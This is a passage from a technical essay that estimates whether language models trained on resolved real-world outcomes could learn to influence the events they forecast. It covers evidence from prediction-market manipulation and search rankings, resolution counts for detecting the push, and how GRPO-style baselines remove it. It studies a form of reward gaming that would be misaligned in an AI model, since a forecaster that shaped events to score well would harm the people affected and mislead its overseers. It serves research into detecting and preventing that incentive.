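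It's unclear whether a price change would last longer in a large market than in a small one. *When Predictions Become News* describes a large order in October 2012 that raised Mitt Romney's price on the betting site Intrade by about 8 points before it quickly fell back. The essay estimates that moving a 2028 presidential contract on Kalshi from 30 to 33 cents would cost a little over $30,000, and predicts that other traders would reverse the move at once. Rasooly and Rozzi's model instead predicts that a change of a given size would last longer in a very large market, though they have not tested this. In the model, reversing the change would cost more, and traders might take such an expensive bet as a sign of real information.

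### When traders can move the outcome

The bets on Manifold changed prices but probably didn't affect the events. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract whose outcome traders could change directly. The contract, which the prediction market Polymarket launched in February 2026, pays $1 if bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds it can buy or sell bitcoin just before the window closes to try to push the price above or below the starting price.

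After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was much larger when the contract was close to even odds and a small price move could decide it. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, and in the near-even windows about a quarter of it did. Dai and colleagues take the reversal as a sign of manipulation, since a price change caused by real news should last.

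They then picked out the tenth of windows with the largest late trading relative to the rest of the window, 1,613 out of 16,073. A side that Polymarket gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. In windows close to even odds, the less likely side won 65% of the time when the late trading favoured it, compared with 41% normally.

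These comparisons don't show that someone manipulated every one of those windows. A large order moves the price whatever the trader's motive, and Dai and colleagues identified likely manipulators from their profits, not from direct evidence of intent. But luck doesn't easily explain why the 821 accounts they identified made $8.2 million in the windows with heavy late trading and roughly broke even in the rest. Hedging is also unlikely to explain the trades that overturned near-certain outcomes, because a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to hedge.

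These results don't measure the influence slope of a published forecast. The traders moved the outcome by trading bitcoin, and a system that only publishes a forecast could do the same only if its readers traded on it in the final seconds. There is also no sign that high odds attracted manipulation against the favourite. In the windows where one side had at least a 90% chance, late trading went against the favourite 304 times and with it 300 times. Such manipulation is possible in principle, since a contract bought for 5 cents pays $1 if it succeeds, and it would make confident forecasts self-defeating.

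Two questions about the same asset on the same day can differ greatly in how easy they are to influence. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of closing price as its five-minute contract, but late trading rose by only about 7% when it settled, with no detectable effect on the bitcoin price. The settlement rule also made a large difference. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, which was soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much, and the manipulation largely disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the heavily traded windows during the 79 days before the change made about $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

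### Search results and advertisements

A search engine's predictions can affect clicks without anyone having to believe them. If the engine predicts that people will click on a page and moves it to the top, more people see the page and click on it.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how a search result's position affects its clicks, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged results. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. Moving the top Google result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. On searches where advertisements or shopping boxes normally appear, adding them as well as moving the top result down cut its clicks by 66%.

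Converting the extension's results to a slope requires assumptions, because the extension changed pages' positions rather than the engine's predictions. Suppose a page gets 30% of clicks in first place and loses 42% of them in second place, leaving it with 17.4%. Suppose also that the engine puts the page first only when it predicts a chance of a click above 25%. Raising the forecast from 20% to 30% then raises the actual chance by 12.6 points, an average slope of about 1.3 over that range.

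With those numbers, two different forecasts would each match the click rate they produce. A forecast of 30% puts the page first, where it gets 30% of clicks, and a forecast of 17.4% leaves it second with 17.4%. The expected Brier loss is 0.21 for the higher forecast and about 0.14 for the lower one, so a system rewarded only for its Brier score on this page would do better by keeping it in second place. Search companies' desire for clicks could easily outweigh this incentive.

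Advertisements show a smaller effect in absolute terms, because people rarely click on them. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on observational estimates by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than in the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023. If raising the predicted click rate by one percentage point were enough to gain the first slot, the average slope over that point would be 0.48. The slope would be steeper if a smaller increase were enough, and it is zero where a change in the prediction leaves the order unchanged.

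The slope also depends on which clicks the system predicts. *Market or Markets?* (2024) describes a natural experiment by Edelman and Lai in which small differences in search wording determined whether Google showed its own flight-search box. The box increased paid clicks to travel agencies by 65% and reduced unpaid clicks by 55%. Google could therefore easily influence the outcome of a forecast of either kind of click, but it would have less influence over total clicks to travel agencies because the two effects partly cancel.

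### Why most slopes are near zero

The table gives the rough size of the slope for different kinds of questions, with its sign in a separate column. "Measured" means the number is an estimate from an experiment, "calculated" means it follows from an experiment plus the assumptions above, and "guess" means no experiment directly supports it.

| What the system forecasts | Size of slope | Sign | Resolutions a year |
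|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature in one city | 0 (guess) | None | 365 |
| Ordinary news events, with few readers | Below 0.001 (guess) | Either | About 180,000, at 500 a day |
| A national election, as one of many forecasts | Below 0.01 (guess) | Either | A few (guess) |
| A national election, as the only forecast voters see | 0 to 0.5 (calculated) | Either | A few (guess) |
| Bitcoin's direction over five minutes, if nobody trades on the forecast | 0 (guess) | None | About 105,000 |
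| A bank run or an official's decision, with the decision-makers reading | 0.1 to 1 or more (guess) | Either | A few (guess) |
| Later prices on a small prediction market | 0.56 to 0.75 (measured for bets, not forecasts) | Positive | Thousands (guess) |
| Clicks on a search advertisement close to changing place | About 0.5 (calculated) | Positive | Billions (guess) |
| Clicks on a top search result close to changing place | About 1.3 (calculated) | Positive | Billions (guess) |

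Slopes vary so much because each is the product of several factors: how likely people are to see the forecast, how likely they are to act on it, and how much their actions change the outcome. For the temperature in Dallas, the last factor is zero. For most news events, some people could change the outcome, but they are unlikely to see the forecast or to act on it if they do. Even a famous election forecast reaches voters who already have other information and mostly vote as they would have anyway. A ranking system's forecast affects users without their reading it, because it determines what they see.

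Among questions about public events, forecasts probably move outcomes most where a few people control the outcome and pay attention to the forecast. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that prediction market exchanges and the US regulator should refuse to list contracts on narrow outcomes that market participants can influence or control. A developer could leave such questions out of training, but would first have to recognise them.

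An average slope can therefore be misleading. If 95 of 100 questions have a slope of zero and the other five have a slope of 0.2, the average is 0.01, as in the running example, but no question has a slope near 0.01.

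## How many resolutions it takes to detect the push

In the running example, the event responds to the published forecast with a slope of 0.01, and the resulting push on the forecast is 0.006. Training uses only outcomes, not these two numbers. Outcomes are mostly chance, so the push appears only when many of them are averaged.

No published study seems to have counted how many outcomes it takes to detect the push, so the counts below are calculations. They assume that the system publishes one forecast per question, that each question has its own independent outcome, that the slope is the same at every forecast the model gives, and that the baseline doesn't depend on the outcome. Real counts could be very different, because some common training methods use a baseline that does depend on the outcome, and related questions don't have independent outcomes.

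### What one resolution contributes

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the textbook form of the sampled-answer update, called REINFORCE. The update multiplies the reward by the change in the model's parameters that would make the sampled answer more likely. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the update as long as the baseline is independent of the sampled answer.

If the forecasts follow a bell curve and training adjusts only their average, the estimate from one resolution is

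(reward − baseline) × (forecast − average forecast) / s².

A forecast below the average that beats the baseline therefore pushes the average down.

For simplicity, suppose the model gives only two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, equally often. The baseline is then the average reward, about −0.17.

| Published forecast | Event happens? | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Estimate of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
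| 0.9 | Yes | −0.01 | +0.16 | +1.6 |
| 0.9 | No | −0.81 | −0.64 | −6.4 |
| 0.7 | Yes | −0.09 | +0.08 | −0.8 |
| 0.7 | No | −0.49 | −0.32 | +3.2 |

Without influence, the event happens 80% of the time after either forecast, and the estimates average zero. With a slope of 0.01, it happens 80.1% of the time after the high forecast and 79.9% after the low one. The estimates average 0.008 after the high forecast and 0.004 after the low one, or 0.006 overall, which is the push. But each estimate is more than a hundred times the size of the push and is positive or negative by chance.

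### The signal-to-noise ratio

The same calculation works for any forecast and spread. Let d be the forecast's deviation from its average, and let u be the surprise in the outcome, which is 1 − p if the event happens and −p if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, with the average reward as the baseline, the reward minus the baseline is

(2p − 1)u + 2du + (s² − d²).

Usually the first term matters most. It is the stake, 2p − 1, times the surprise. To get the estimate, multiply it by d/s².

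The signal comes from the influence slope, b. A deviation of d makes the event slightly more or less likely, so the surprise averages bd instead of zero. The estimate therefore averages b(2p − 1), which is the push described earlier.

The noise comes from the surprise, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), or 0.4 for an event with a probability of 80%. Multiplying this standard deviation by the stake, 2p − 1, and dividing by the spread, s, gives (2p − 1)√(p(1 − p))/s, which is 2.4 in the running example.

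Dividing the signal by the noise cancels the stake and leaves

b s / √(p(1 − p)).

In the running example, this ratio is 0.0025 per resolution. Averaging over many resolutions reduces the noise by the square root of their number, so the number needed for a ratio of one is

p(1 − p) / (b² s²),

or 160,000 resolutions.

Because the stake cancels, a scoring rule with a stronger push doesn't make the push easier to detect. At 80%, the logarithmic score pushes more than twice as hard as the Brier score, but the main noise term grows by the same factor. Multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't change how easy the push is to detect either.

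The two smaller terms add noise without adding signal. With forecasts on a bell curve, they raise the number of resolutions needed from 160,000 to about 216,000. Without a baseline, it would be about 315,000.

Near 50%, the stake and the main noise term both shrink toward zero, but the noise from the 2du term does not, so the short formula underestimates how many resolutions are needed. For an event with a probability of 55%, the short formula gives about 250,000 resolutions and the full calculation gives about 3.3 million. At exactly 50%, there is no push to detect.

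A ratio of one is also a low standard, because chance alone would produce an average that far from zero about a third of the time. A conventional statistical test, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), requires a ratio of about 2.8 and therefore nearly eight times as many resolutions. In the running example, that is about 1.3 million resolutions, or 1.7 million including the smaller noise terms.

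The table uses the short formula for an event with a probability of 80%. The last column assumes 500 resolutions a day, matching the daily question target of FutureWorld, the live training system described earlier.

| Slope (b) | Spread (s) | Resolutions for a ratio of one | Resolutions for 80% power | Time to a ratio of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,600 | 13,000 | 3 days |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6,400 | 50,000 | 13 days |
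| 0.01 | 0.1 | 160,000 | 1.3 million | 11 months |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 640,000 | 5 million | 3.5 years |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 16 million | 130 million | 88 years |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 64 million | 500 million | 350 years |

The number of resolutions needed depends on the squares of both the slope and the spread, so a slope ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. At this pace, the push can't be detected for ordinary news events, whose slopes are probably below 0.001. A ranking system that scores billions of clicks could pass any of these counts quickly.

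### How widely real models spread their forecasts

The spread is probably smaller than 0.1. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation across runs averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With a spread of 0.04, the running example needs a million resolutions to reach a ratio of one.

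*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found even less variation when language models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The median standard deviation across repeated runs was about 2 percentage points for every model. With a standard deviation that small, it takes 4 million resolutions to detect the push.

Medians can hide a few questions with very wide spreads, which provide most of the information because information grows with the square of the spread. In the cancer-trial study, the DeepSeek model gave the same answer in all six runs on 43% of the trials, but its answers jumped between 0 and 100% on another 21%. If a system published forecasts of 0% or 100% at random for events with even odds and a slope of 0.01, the forecasts would be useless, but an analyst comparing the outcomes would need only about 10,000 resolutions for a ratio of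 one.

Neither study measured the spread during reinforcement learning, when developers may sample with more randomness to keep the answers varied. The spread could therefore be wider in training than in these tests.

### Why a language model may need more

The calculation treats the forecast as one adjustable number, but a language model reaches its forecast through many steps. Ordinary sampled-answer training credits every step for the final reward, including those that made no difference.

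In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) calculate how much steps that cannot affect the reward lower the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define in the same way as here. These steps add noise but contribute nothing to the average. The resulting ratio is roughly that of an ideal method, which credits only the steps that matter, multiplied by the square root of the fraction of steps that matter. In a simulated task where they could set this fraction, their formula explained 99.9% of the variation.

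If only one step in a hundred affected the forecast, the ratio could be about ten times lower than under the ideal method, and the number of resolutions needed about a hundred times higher. This is a rough extrapolation, since their result doesn't specify a constant factor and assumes that each step either matters or doesn't.

The push is also harder to detect when the learner has more settings to adjust. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Roberts and Tedrake measure the signal as the squared size of the update along the true gradient, and the noise as its squared size in all other directions. For a simple learner that tries random changes to its settings, with no noise in the reward, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3/(N − 1), where N is the number of settings. When they tested such learners on problems with two to ten settings, both the ratio and the progress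 after 100 updates fell as the number of settings increased.

Their definition needs care when the reward is very noisy, because it counts any step along the gradient as signal, even one in exactly the wrong direction. Even a random walk that ignores the reward has a ratio of 1/(N − 1). In the running example, chance contributes 160,000 times as much variance to the reward as the forecast's influence does, so their formula gives a ratio only about one part in 80,000 above the random walk's.

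Roberts and Tedrake also find that noise makes wider sampling worthwhile, until the samples no longer reflect the local slope. They recommend trying changes of one fixed size instead of drawing them from a bell curve. For a single forecast, this means using two values, such as 0.7 and 0.9. In the running example, this would reduce the number of resolutions needed from about 216,000 to 178,000.

### How an analyst would look for influence

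In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, the statisticians Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) studied nearly the same problem as outside observers of the predictor. They wanted to know whether a search engine's predictions were changing the data used for its later predictions. Their example is a classifier that decides whether a search result is news. The engine features results that score highly, so more people click on them, and the extra clicks make the results look even more like news.

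Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without a feedback loop, so a correlation between them doesn't prove that there is one. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random amount to each live prediction and check whether later predictions correlate with it. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so later predictions can depend on it only if the system's output has affected its own input.

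Their first theorem gives the precision of this method when the effect is a straight line. With n independent predictions, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

(variance of the later predictions) / (n × variance of the added noise).

For a forecaster, the outcome can replace the later prediction, and the spread can replace the added noise. The variance of the estimated slope is then p(1 − p)/(n s²). Setting its square root equal to the slope b and solving for n gives p(1 − p)/(b² s²), the same count as before. An analyst who regresses outcomes on random deviations in the forecast therefore also needs 160,000 resolutions in the running example.

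The analyst's regression has two small advantages over reward-based training. It uses the outcome directly, which avoids the smaller noise terms in the reward, and it can find the slope at 50%, where there is no push.

A second theorem in the paper reduces the noise by subtracting the part of the later prediction that was already predictable. Suppose half of a forecaster's questions have a probability of 80% and half 20%. If an analyst ignores this, the outcome variance is 0.25 and detecting the push takes 250,000 resolutions. Subtracting each question's forecast from its outcome lowers the variance to 0.16 and the number of resolutions needed to 160,000.

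Wager and colleagues tested the method on logs from a classifier in a working search engine. They fit the model on half of about 100,000 data points and simulated feedback on the other half, using about six rules that raised certain inputs after a high prediction. Over five simulated periods, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log odds, or about 1.6 percentage points for a forecast of 80%. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules didn't fit its assumptions.

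This is encouraging for strong feedback, but it doesn't show that the method could detect a slope of 0.01 in yes-or-no outcomes. The feedback was artificial, and a later prediction is usually much less noisy than a single event. Such a slope would have been hard to detect even in the paper's other simulations, which used 100,000 predictions, natural noise of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25. If those were the only sources of variation, the first theorem would give a standard error of about 0.006, so a slope of 0.01 would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

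### What it costs to find out

Adding more noise makes influence easier to detect but makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, simulate this trade-off over a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items, with a feedback slope of 0.3. They estimate the feedback each week and remove it from the next predictions. Of the noise levels they show, a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. With 0.1, the early corrections were poor, and with 1.3, the added noise harmed the predictions more than the better feedback estimates improved them.

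Under the Brier rule, random variation with a standard deviation of s adds s² to the expected loss of each forecast. In the running example, that is 0.01 per forecast, or 1,600 in total over 160,000 forecasts. Halving the standard deviation quarters the added loss per forecast but quadruples the number of forecasts needed, so the total is still 1,600.

The best possible use of the influence lowers the loss by only about 0.000009 per forecast. A forecaster would need about 170 million further forecasts to make up for the extra loss from experimenting enough to reach even a ratio of one. Deliberately experimenting to find such a small slope would therefore not be worthwhile for almost any forecaster whose only goal is a good score. Reinforcement learning already varies the forecasts for other reasons, so it produces the information about influence as a by-product.

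### Why the noise grows during training

The calculation keeps the spread fixed at 0.1, but training tends to reduce it because a model that has become more confident in its reasoning gives more similar answers each time.

The Brier score also directly rewards a narrower spread of forecasts. In the running example, the expected reward rises by about 0.196 for each unit the spread shrinks, which is more than 30 times the push on the average forecast. If training could adjust the spread as easily as the average, the model would learn to narrow its forecasts long before it learned to influence the outcome. Some developers add a reward for varied answers, which would slow the narrowing.

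Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, study simulated control problems, such as steering a moving object to a target. They divide the variance of the gradient estimate by the square of the true gradient. For a single adjustable number, the result is the number of samples needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of one. When the learner's random variation is small compared with the variation in its starting conditions, this result grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the learner's actions. The forecasting formula depends on the spread in the same way.

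In Han and Yang's examples, the noise usually increased relative to the signal as the learner approached the best solution, because the gradient shrinks near the optimum and the best solution in their linear problems has no random variation. The learner settled smoothly with exact gradients but began to oscillate with sampled ones. In one case, a single bad update near the optimum caused its performance to collapse. Han and Yang studied the plain method without a baseline and did not test language models, so only the general pattern applies here.

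A narrowing spread can limit the total evidence, however long training continues. If the spread starts at 0.1 and halves after every 10,000 resolutions, each block of 10,000 carries a quarter as much information as the one before. Even an endless series would provide only as much information as about 13,300 resolutions at the original spread, far short of 160,000.

The accuracy term also becomes hard to detect near the optimum. If the average forecast is off by 10 percentage points, the accuracy term is 0.2, and a few hundred resolutions are enough for a ratio of one. An error of 1 point takes about 20,000 resolutions, and an error of 0.3 points takes about 216,000, the same as the influence term. So if a reward-trained model has too little data for the influence term to be detected, it also has too little to correct an error of 0.3 points.

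Simply counting how often the events happened would reveal that error after about 18,000 resolutions, so sampled rewards are an inefficient way to learn even ordinary accuracy.

### Learners built to estimate their own effect

Some algorithms try to measure the influence term directly. Izzo and colleagues' PerfGD records past versions of a model and the data that followed each one. It divides the changes in the data by the changes in the model's settings to estimate how the data change with the settings. Then it adds the resulting influence term to the ordinary gradient.

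PerfGD requires assumptions that reward-based training doesn't. The developer must know the general form of the data's distribution, such as a bell curve whose centre moves, and must assume that the data changed because the model did. The algorithm can then use the known scoring rule and estimate only how the data responds to the model. In a simulation where spammers adapted to a spam filter, PerfGD reduced the loss by about 9% compared with ordinary repeated gradient descent.

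When a forecaster's slope is small, its past versions provide poor evidence because they tend to be too similar. Suppose one version forecasts 80% on average and the next 81%. With a slope of 0.01, the event rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points. Reaching a ratio of one would take about 32 million resolutions for each version. Any unrelated change in the world between the two periods could also easily be larger than the effect.

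Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, make up for the lack of variety by deliberately altering the model. For each adjustable setting, their algorithm deploys one version with the setting slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, then compares the data that follow. This works for more kinds of data than PerfGD's guarantees cover, but each update requires 2n + 1 batches of data for a model with n settings. A variant uses fewer batches by measuring the effect of every setting once and then refreshing those measurements one at a time.

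One of their simulations resembles a forecaster that has reached a fixed point. At the starting settings, the accuracy term was zero but the influence term was not. PerfGD begins by following the accuracy term, so it barely moved and never produced the varied history it needed. The new algorithm found the influence term by trying altered versions of those settings.

A developer can't alter a language model's billions of settings one at a time, but could still apply the idea to a single number, such as a fixed amount added to every forecast. This would take three batches per update, and the outcomes would be just as noisy as before. In the worst-case analysis, halving the acceptable error can multiply the data needed by 32. Hamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are especially sensitive to noise when the model has a small effect on the data, a case outside their main focus.

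Assuming more about how the data respond to the model can remove much of the noise. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, assume that the developer knows how the model shifts the data, for example by moving every data point a known distance. In their bell-curve example, the variance of their estimate does not grow with the number of dimensions, while the variance of the score-based estimate used by Izzo and colleagues does.

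This wouldn't help much with the forecasting problem. Anyone who knows how the forecast shifts the event's probability already knows the slope. Also, in the classification problems that Cyffers and colleagues analyse, the model can change people's features but not the proportion who belong to each class, whereas a forecaster's influence changes the equivalent proportion, the share of events that happen.

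### The push comes before detection

Influence can affect a model before training reaches any of these counts. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch, even when an analyst does not yet have enough evidence to distinguish the average direction of the updates from chance.

Roberts and Tedrake show that, for their simple learner, the average update follows the true gradient even though individual updates point in almost any direction. Similarly, the estimates in the first table have an expected value of 0.006 from the first resolution, and later resolutions only make it easier to detect.

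Suppose each estimate moves the average forecast by the estimate's size times a small fixed learning rate, ignoring the accuracy term's pull for now. After 1,000 resolutions, the push has raised the forecast by 6 times the learning rate on average, while chance has typically moved it up or down by about 88 times the learning rate. The forecast has therefore risen in about 53% of training runs, compared with 50% without influence. This figure is about 59% after 10,000 resolutions and 84% after 216,000.

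In any short run, luck mostly decides which way the forecast moves. But a developer who trained many copies on separate outcomes would find that their average forecast moved slightly upward. Detecting that movement takes the same total number of resolutions whether they come from one run or many. A single run with 216,000 resolutions would reach a ratio of one, and so would 216 copies with 1,000 each.

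A model trained by supervised fitting gets no reward for influencing events, but an analyst could still measure the slope of outcomes against its published forecasts if the forecasts varied at random.

If developers estimated a slope of zero after 160,000 resolutions at a spread of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.02 on either side. That result would be compatible with a slope of 0.01 and the push that comes with it, but it would also suggest that the slope is probably no larger than about 0.02. If the slope stayed within that limit at every forecast the system might publish, the forecast with the best Brier score could be at most 1 percentage point from the truth.

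## What current training methods do to the signal

Most developers who train language models to forecast use a baseline that depends on the outcome, unlike the one assumed in the resolution counts so far. They have the model answer each question several times, score every answer against the same real outcome, and then compare the scores. This removes most of the noise, but also almost all of the reward for influencing the event.

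### Comparing answers to the same question

The most common algorithm in these training runs is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It subtracts the group's average reward, the simple baseline introduced earlier, from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Instead of this average, older methods use a *critic*, a second model that learns to predict the reward and is typically as large as the model being trained.

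*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed another way to avoid the critic. The model answers once with its usual randomness and once by picking the most likely next word at every step. The second answer's reward is the baseline for the first. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives this formula and describes a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. For a group of G answers, that is the same as subtracting the group average and multiplying by G/(G − 1), so the results below for GRPO apply to it too.

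Both algorithms became popular on tasks where the reward depends only on the answer. For example, a maths solution is right or wrong regardless of what other solutions the model tried. But a forecast's reward also depends on an event that the forecast may influence.

### Why the influence term cancels

This derivation is a calculation from the published algorithms, not a finding of the papers that describe them. It assumes the Brier score, a forecast that starts at a fixed point, and the same update formula as before, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

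Suppose the model answers 0.7 and 0.9, and the developer scores both against the same outcome. The 0.9 answer scores 0.08 better if the event happens, and the 0.7 answer scores 0.32 better if it doesn't. If the event has an 80% chance of happening, the two answers score equally on average.

Suppose the developer publishes the 0.9 answer, which raises the probability to 80.1%. That answer then leads by 0.0004 on average. If the developer publishes the 0.7 answer, the probability falls to 79.9% and the 0.7 answer leads by 0.0004. The published forecast gains in both cases because the probability moves slightly toward it. If the developer publishes each equally often, the gains cancel and training does not favor the higher forecast. By contrast, the 0.9 answer led by 0.0012 when each answer had its own outcome.

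The same thing happens with any number of answers. Let p now be the model's average forecast, d an answer's deviation from that average, and u the surprise in the outcome. Apart from a constant, the answer's reward is

(2p − 1)u + 2du − d².

The first term, the stake times the surprise, contains the push b(2p − 1) and most of the noise. It doesn't contain d, so it is the same for every answer to the question, and subtracting a baseline scored on the same outcome removes it. The second term favours higher answers when the event happens and lower answers when it doesn't, which is how the model learns to be accurate. The third term favours answers close to the average.

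With a large group, the update to the average forecast approaches 2 × (outcome − average forecast). This is the slope that supervised fitting would calculate, so GRPO is close to supervised fitting even though it trains on rewards. The change also reduces the noise in each estimate, from about 2.8 to 0.8 in the running example. Training then needs about 18,000 resolutions instead of 216,000 to reveal an error of 0.3 percentage points, which is about as many as counting how often the events happened would need.

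Some baselines, called hindsight baselines, use information from after the answer. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who wins a game mainly because her teammate Megan is strong. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill avoids this, and it is valid because Alice's play did not cause Megan's skill. *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that a hindsight baseline doesn't bias the gradient under the same condition, that the information is unrelated to the agent's actions.

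The outcome of an event meets that condition when forecasts can't affect it. When they can, subtracting the baseline removes the answer's own effect on the event, as if it were luck. Ye and colleagues' proof that the group average is a harmless baseline fails in this case because a published answer shifts the outcome that determines the whole group's rewards.

A baseline removes an amount of the push equal to the influence slope times the baseline's stake, which is the difference between its value if the event happens and its value if it doesn't. The group average has nearly the same stake as each answer, so it removes nearly all of the push. A baseline that is the same whether or not the event happens removes none of it. Under the logarithmic score, a small part of the push remains even when the answers vary symmetrically, because log odds aren't a linear function of probability.

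### Which answer the developer publishes

The cancellation is exact only if the answers vary symmetrically around their average. Suppose the developer publishes one answer at random from a group of G. The influence that remains, measured relative to an accuracy term of the usual size, is

2bk/G,

where k is the average cubed deviation divided by the average squared deviation. It is zero when the answers are symmetric, and positive when a few answers lie far above the rest.

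For example, a model might answer 0.75 three times as often as 0.95, which still averages 0.8. Here k is 0.1, so with a slope of 0.01 and groups of four, the remaining push is 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy training pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.1, which is 200 times as large, because 0.75 is closer to the truth than 0.95.

Publishing the group average gives the same result. The average varies less than a single answer, so it moves the event less, but all the answers in the group contributed to it, and these two effects offset each other.

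If the developer publishes a separate answer, such as one from an earlier version of the model, no training signal to influence the outcome remains, whatever the shape of the distribution. The answers used in training did not affect the outcome, so no choice of baseline could reward them for doing so. A developer could deliberately exclude this signal by publishing one answer and training only on the others.

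ReMax cancels the push less reliably. If the developer publishes the most likely answer, the sampled answer has no influence, so no push remains. If the developer publishes the sampled answer, the remaining push is 2b times the difference between k and the most likely answer's deviation from the average. In the example with 0.75 and 0.95, this is 0.003, half the original push. If the model instead gives 0.7 and 0.9 almost equally often, with 0.9 slightly more likely, the remaining push is about −0.002.

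The direction of this residue depends on how the model's answers are distributed, not on which outcome is more likely. Forecasts near 100% have more room to vary downward than upward, so outlying answers probably lie toward 50%. With a positive slope, the residue would then also point toward 50%, in the opposite direction to the full influence term.

The same-outcome baseline also blocks most of the reward for persuasive wording. If two answers both give 80% but one explains it in a way that encourages readers to act, they receive the same score on the shared outcome, so wording gives neither an advantage over the group average, whichever one the developer publishes. A link between wording and number could still leave a small part of that reward, as skew does.

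### Baselines that keep the influence term

A developer could instead subtract the average reward over a batch of different questions. Each question has its own outcome, so no single outcome changes the average much. In a batch of 64 questions, each question's reward makes up 1/64 of the average, so subtracting the average removes only about 1/64 of the push.

A learned estimate of the reward removes none of the signal to influence events, as long as the model forms the estimate from the question before seeing the answer or the outcome. The estimate may be higher for easier questions, but it can't depend on whether the event happened.

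Even with these baselines, scoring several answers on one outcome weakens the signal. If the model gives four answers and the developer publishes one, only that one affected the event, so the average push falls to a quarter of its full size, while the main noise term falls only by half. Training therefore needs four times as many outcomes, or 640,000 in the running example.

### A stronger push toward certainty

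The usual version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This doesn't restore the influence term, but it can push forecasts in the same direction for a different reason.

At a forecast of 80%, rewards vary about four times as much between answers when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two cases count about equally, so the rarer case, where the event doesn't happen, loses most of its weight. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the forecast that the update then moves toward. With the Brier score, a large group and a small spread, an honest forecast of 80% is pulled toward about 94%. As the forecast rises, this target also rises toward 100%. The influence term alone would raise the forecast only to 80.31%.

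Training runs show this distortion. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with standard GRPO and no safeguards put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0 or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the figure was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues compared training with and without the division and found that it gradually worsened the Brier and logarithmic scores, though the model still picked the right outcome about as often.

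Both experiments used questions that had already resolved, so influence could not have caused the overconfidence. If a live forecasting system drifts toward extreme forecasts during training, that alone is therefore poor evidence that it has learned to influence events. A developer would first have to rule out the division as the cause.

### What the published runs did

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes the run with the most outcomes. The run used 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. The forecasting model saw each question once, in chronological order, and gave four answers to each under GRPO. The order imitates live forecasting, but all the questions had resolved before training began.

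The paper also tests an algorithm it calls ReMax, but the baseline is a learned estimate of the reward instead of the most likely answer's score. This is the only baseline in these outcome-trained runs that could have kept the influence term. With the larger training set and an average over seven forecasts, this version reached a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, against 0.192 for GRPO without the division. The difference is far too small to support any conclusion about the baselines.

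Mantic's training run, which Thinking Machines published, used about 10,000 resolved questions dated between August 2024 and December 2025. The model gave eight answers to each question, and the developers subtracted the group average as a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. They preferred the Brier score because training was less stable with the logarithmic score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used about 52,000 resolved questions and, according to Ye and colleagues, the same kind of baseline. Most of its questions ask for an answer in words as well as a probability, so the calculations for yes-or-no events apply to it only roughly.

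Two papers from October 2026 describe training models to search for evidence as well as forecast. Ye and colleagues used 1,028 resolved Polymarket events and asked the model to forecast most of them on several dates, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. Forecasts of the same event share an outcome, so there are still only 1,028 outcomes. Each forecast receives only its own reward. Even if the method were used on live events, an early forecast that made the event more certain would get no credit for improving the scores of later forecasts.

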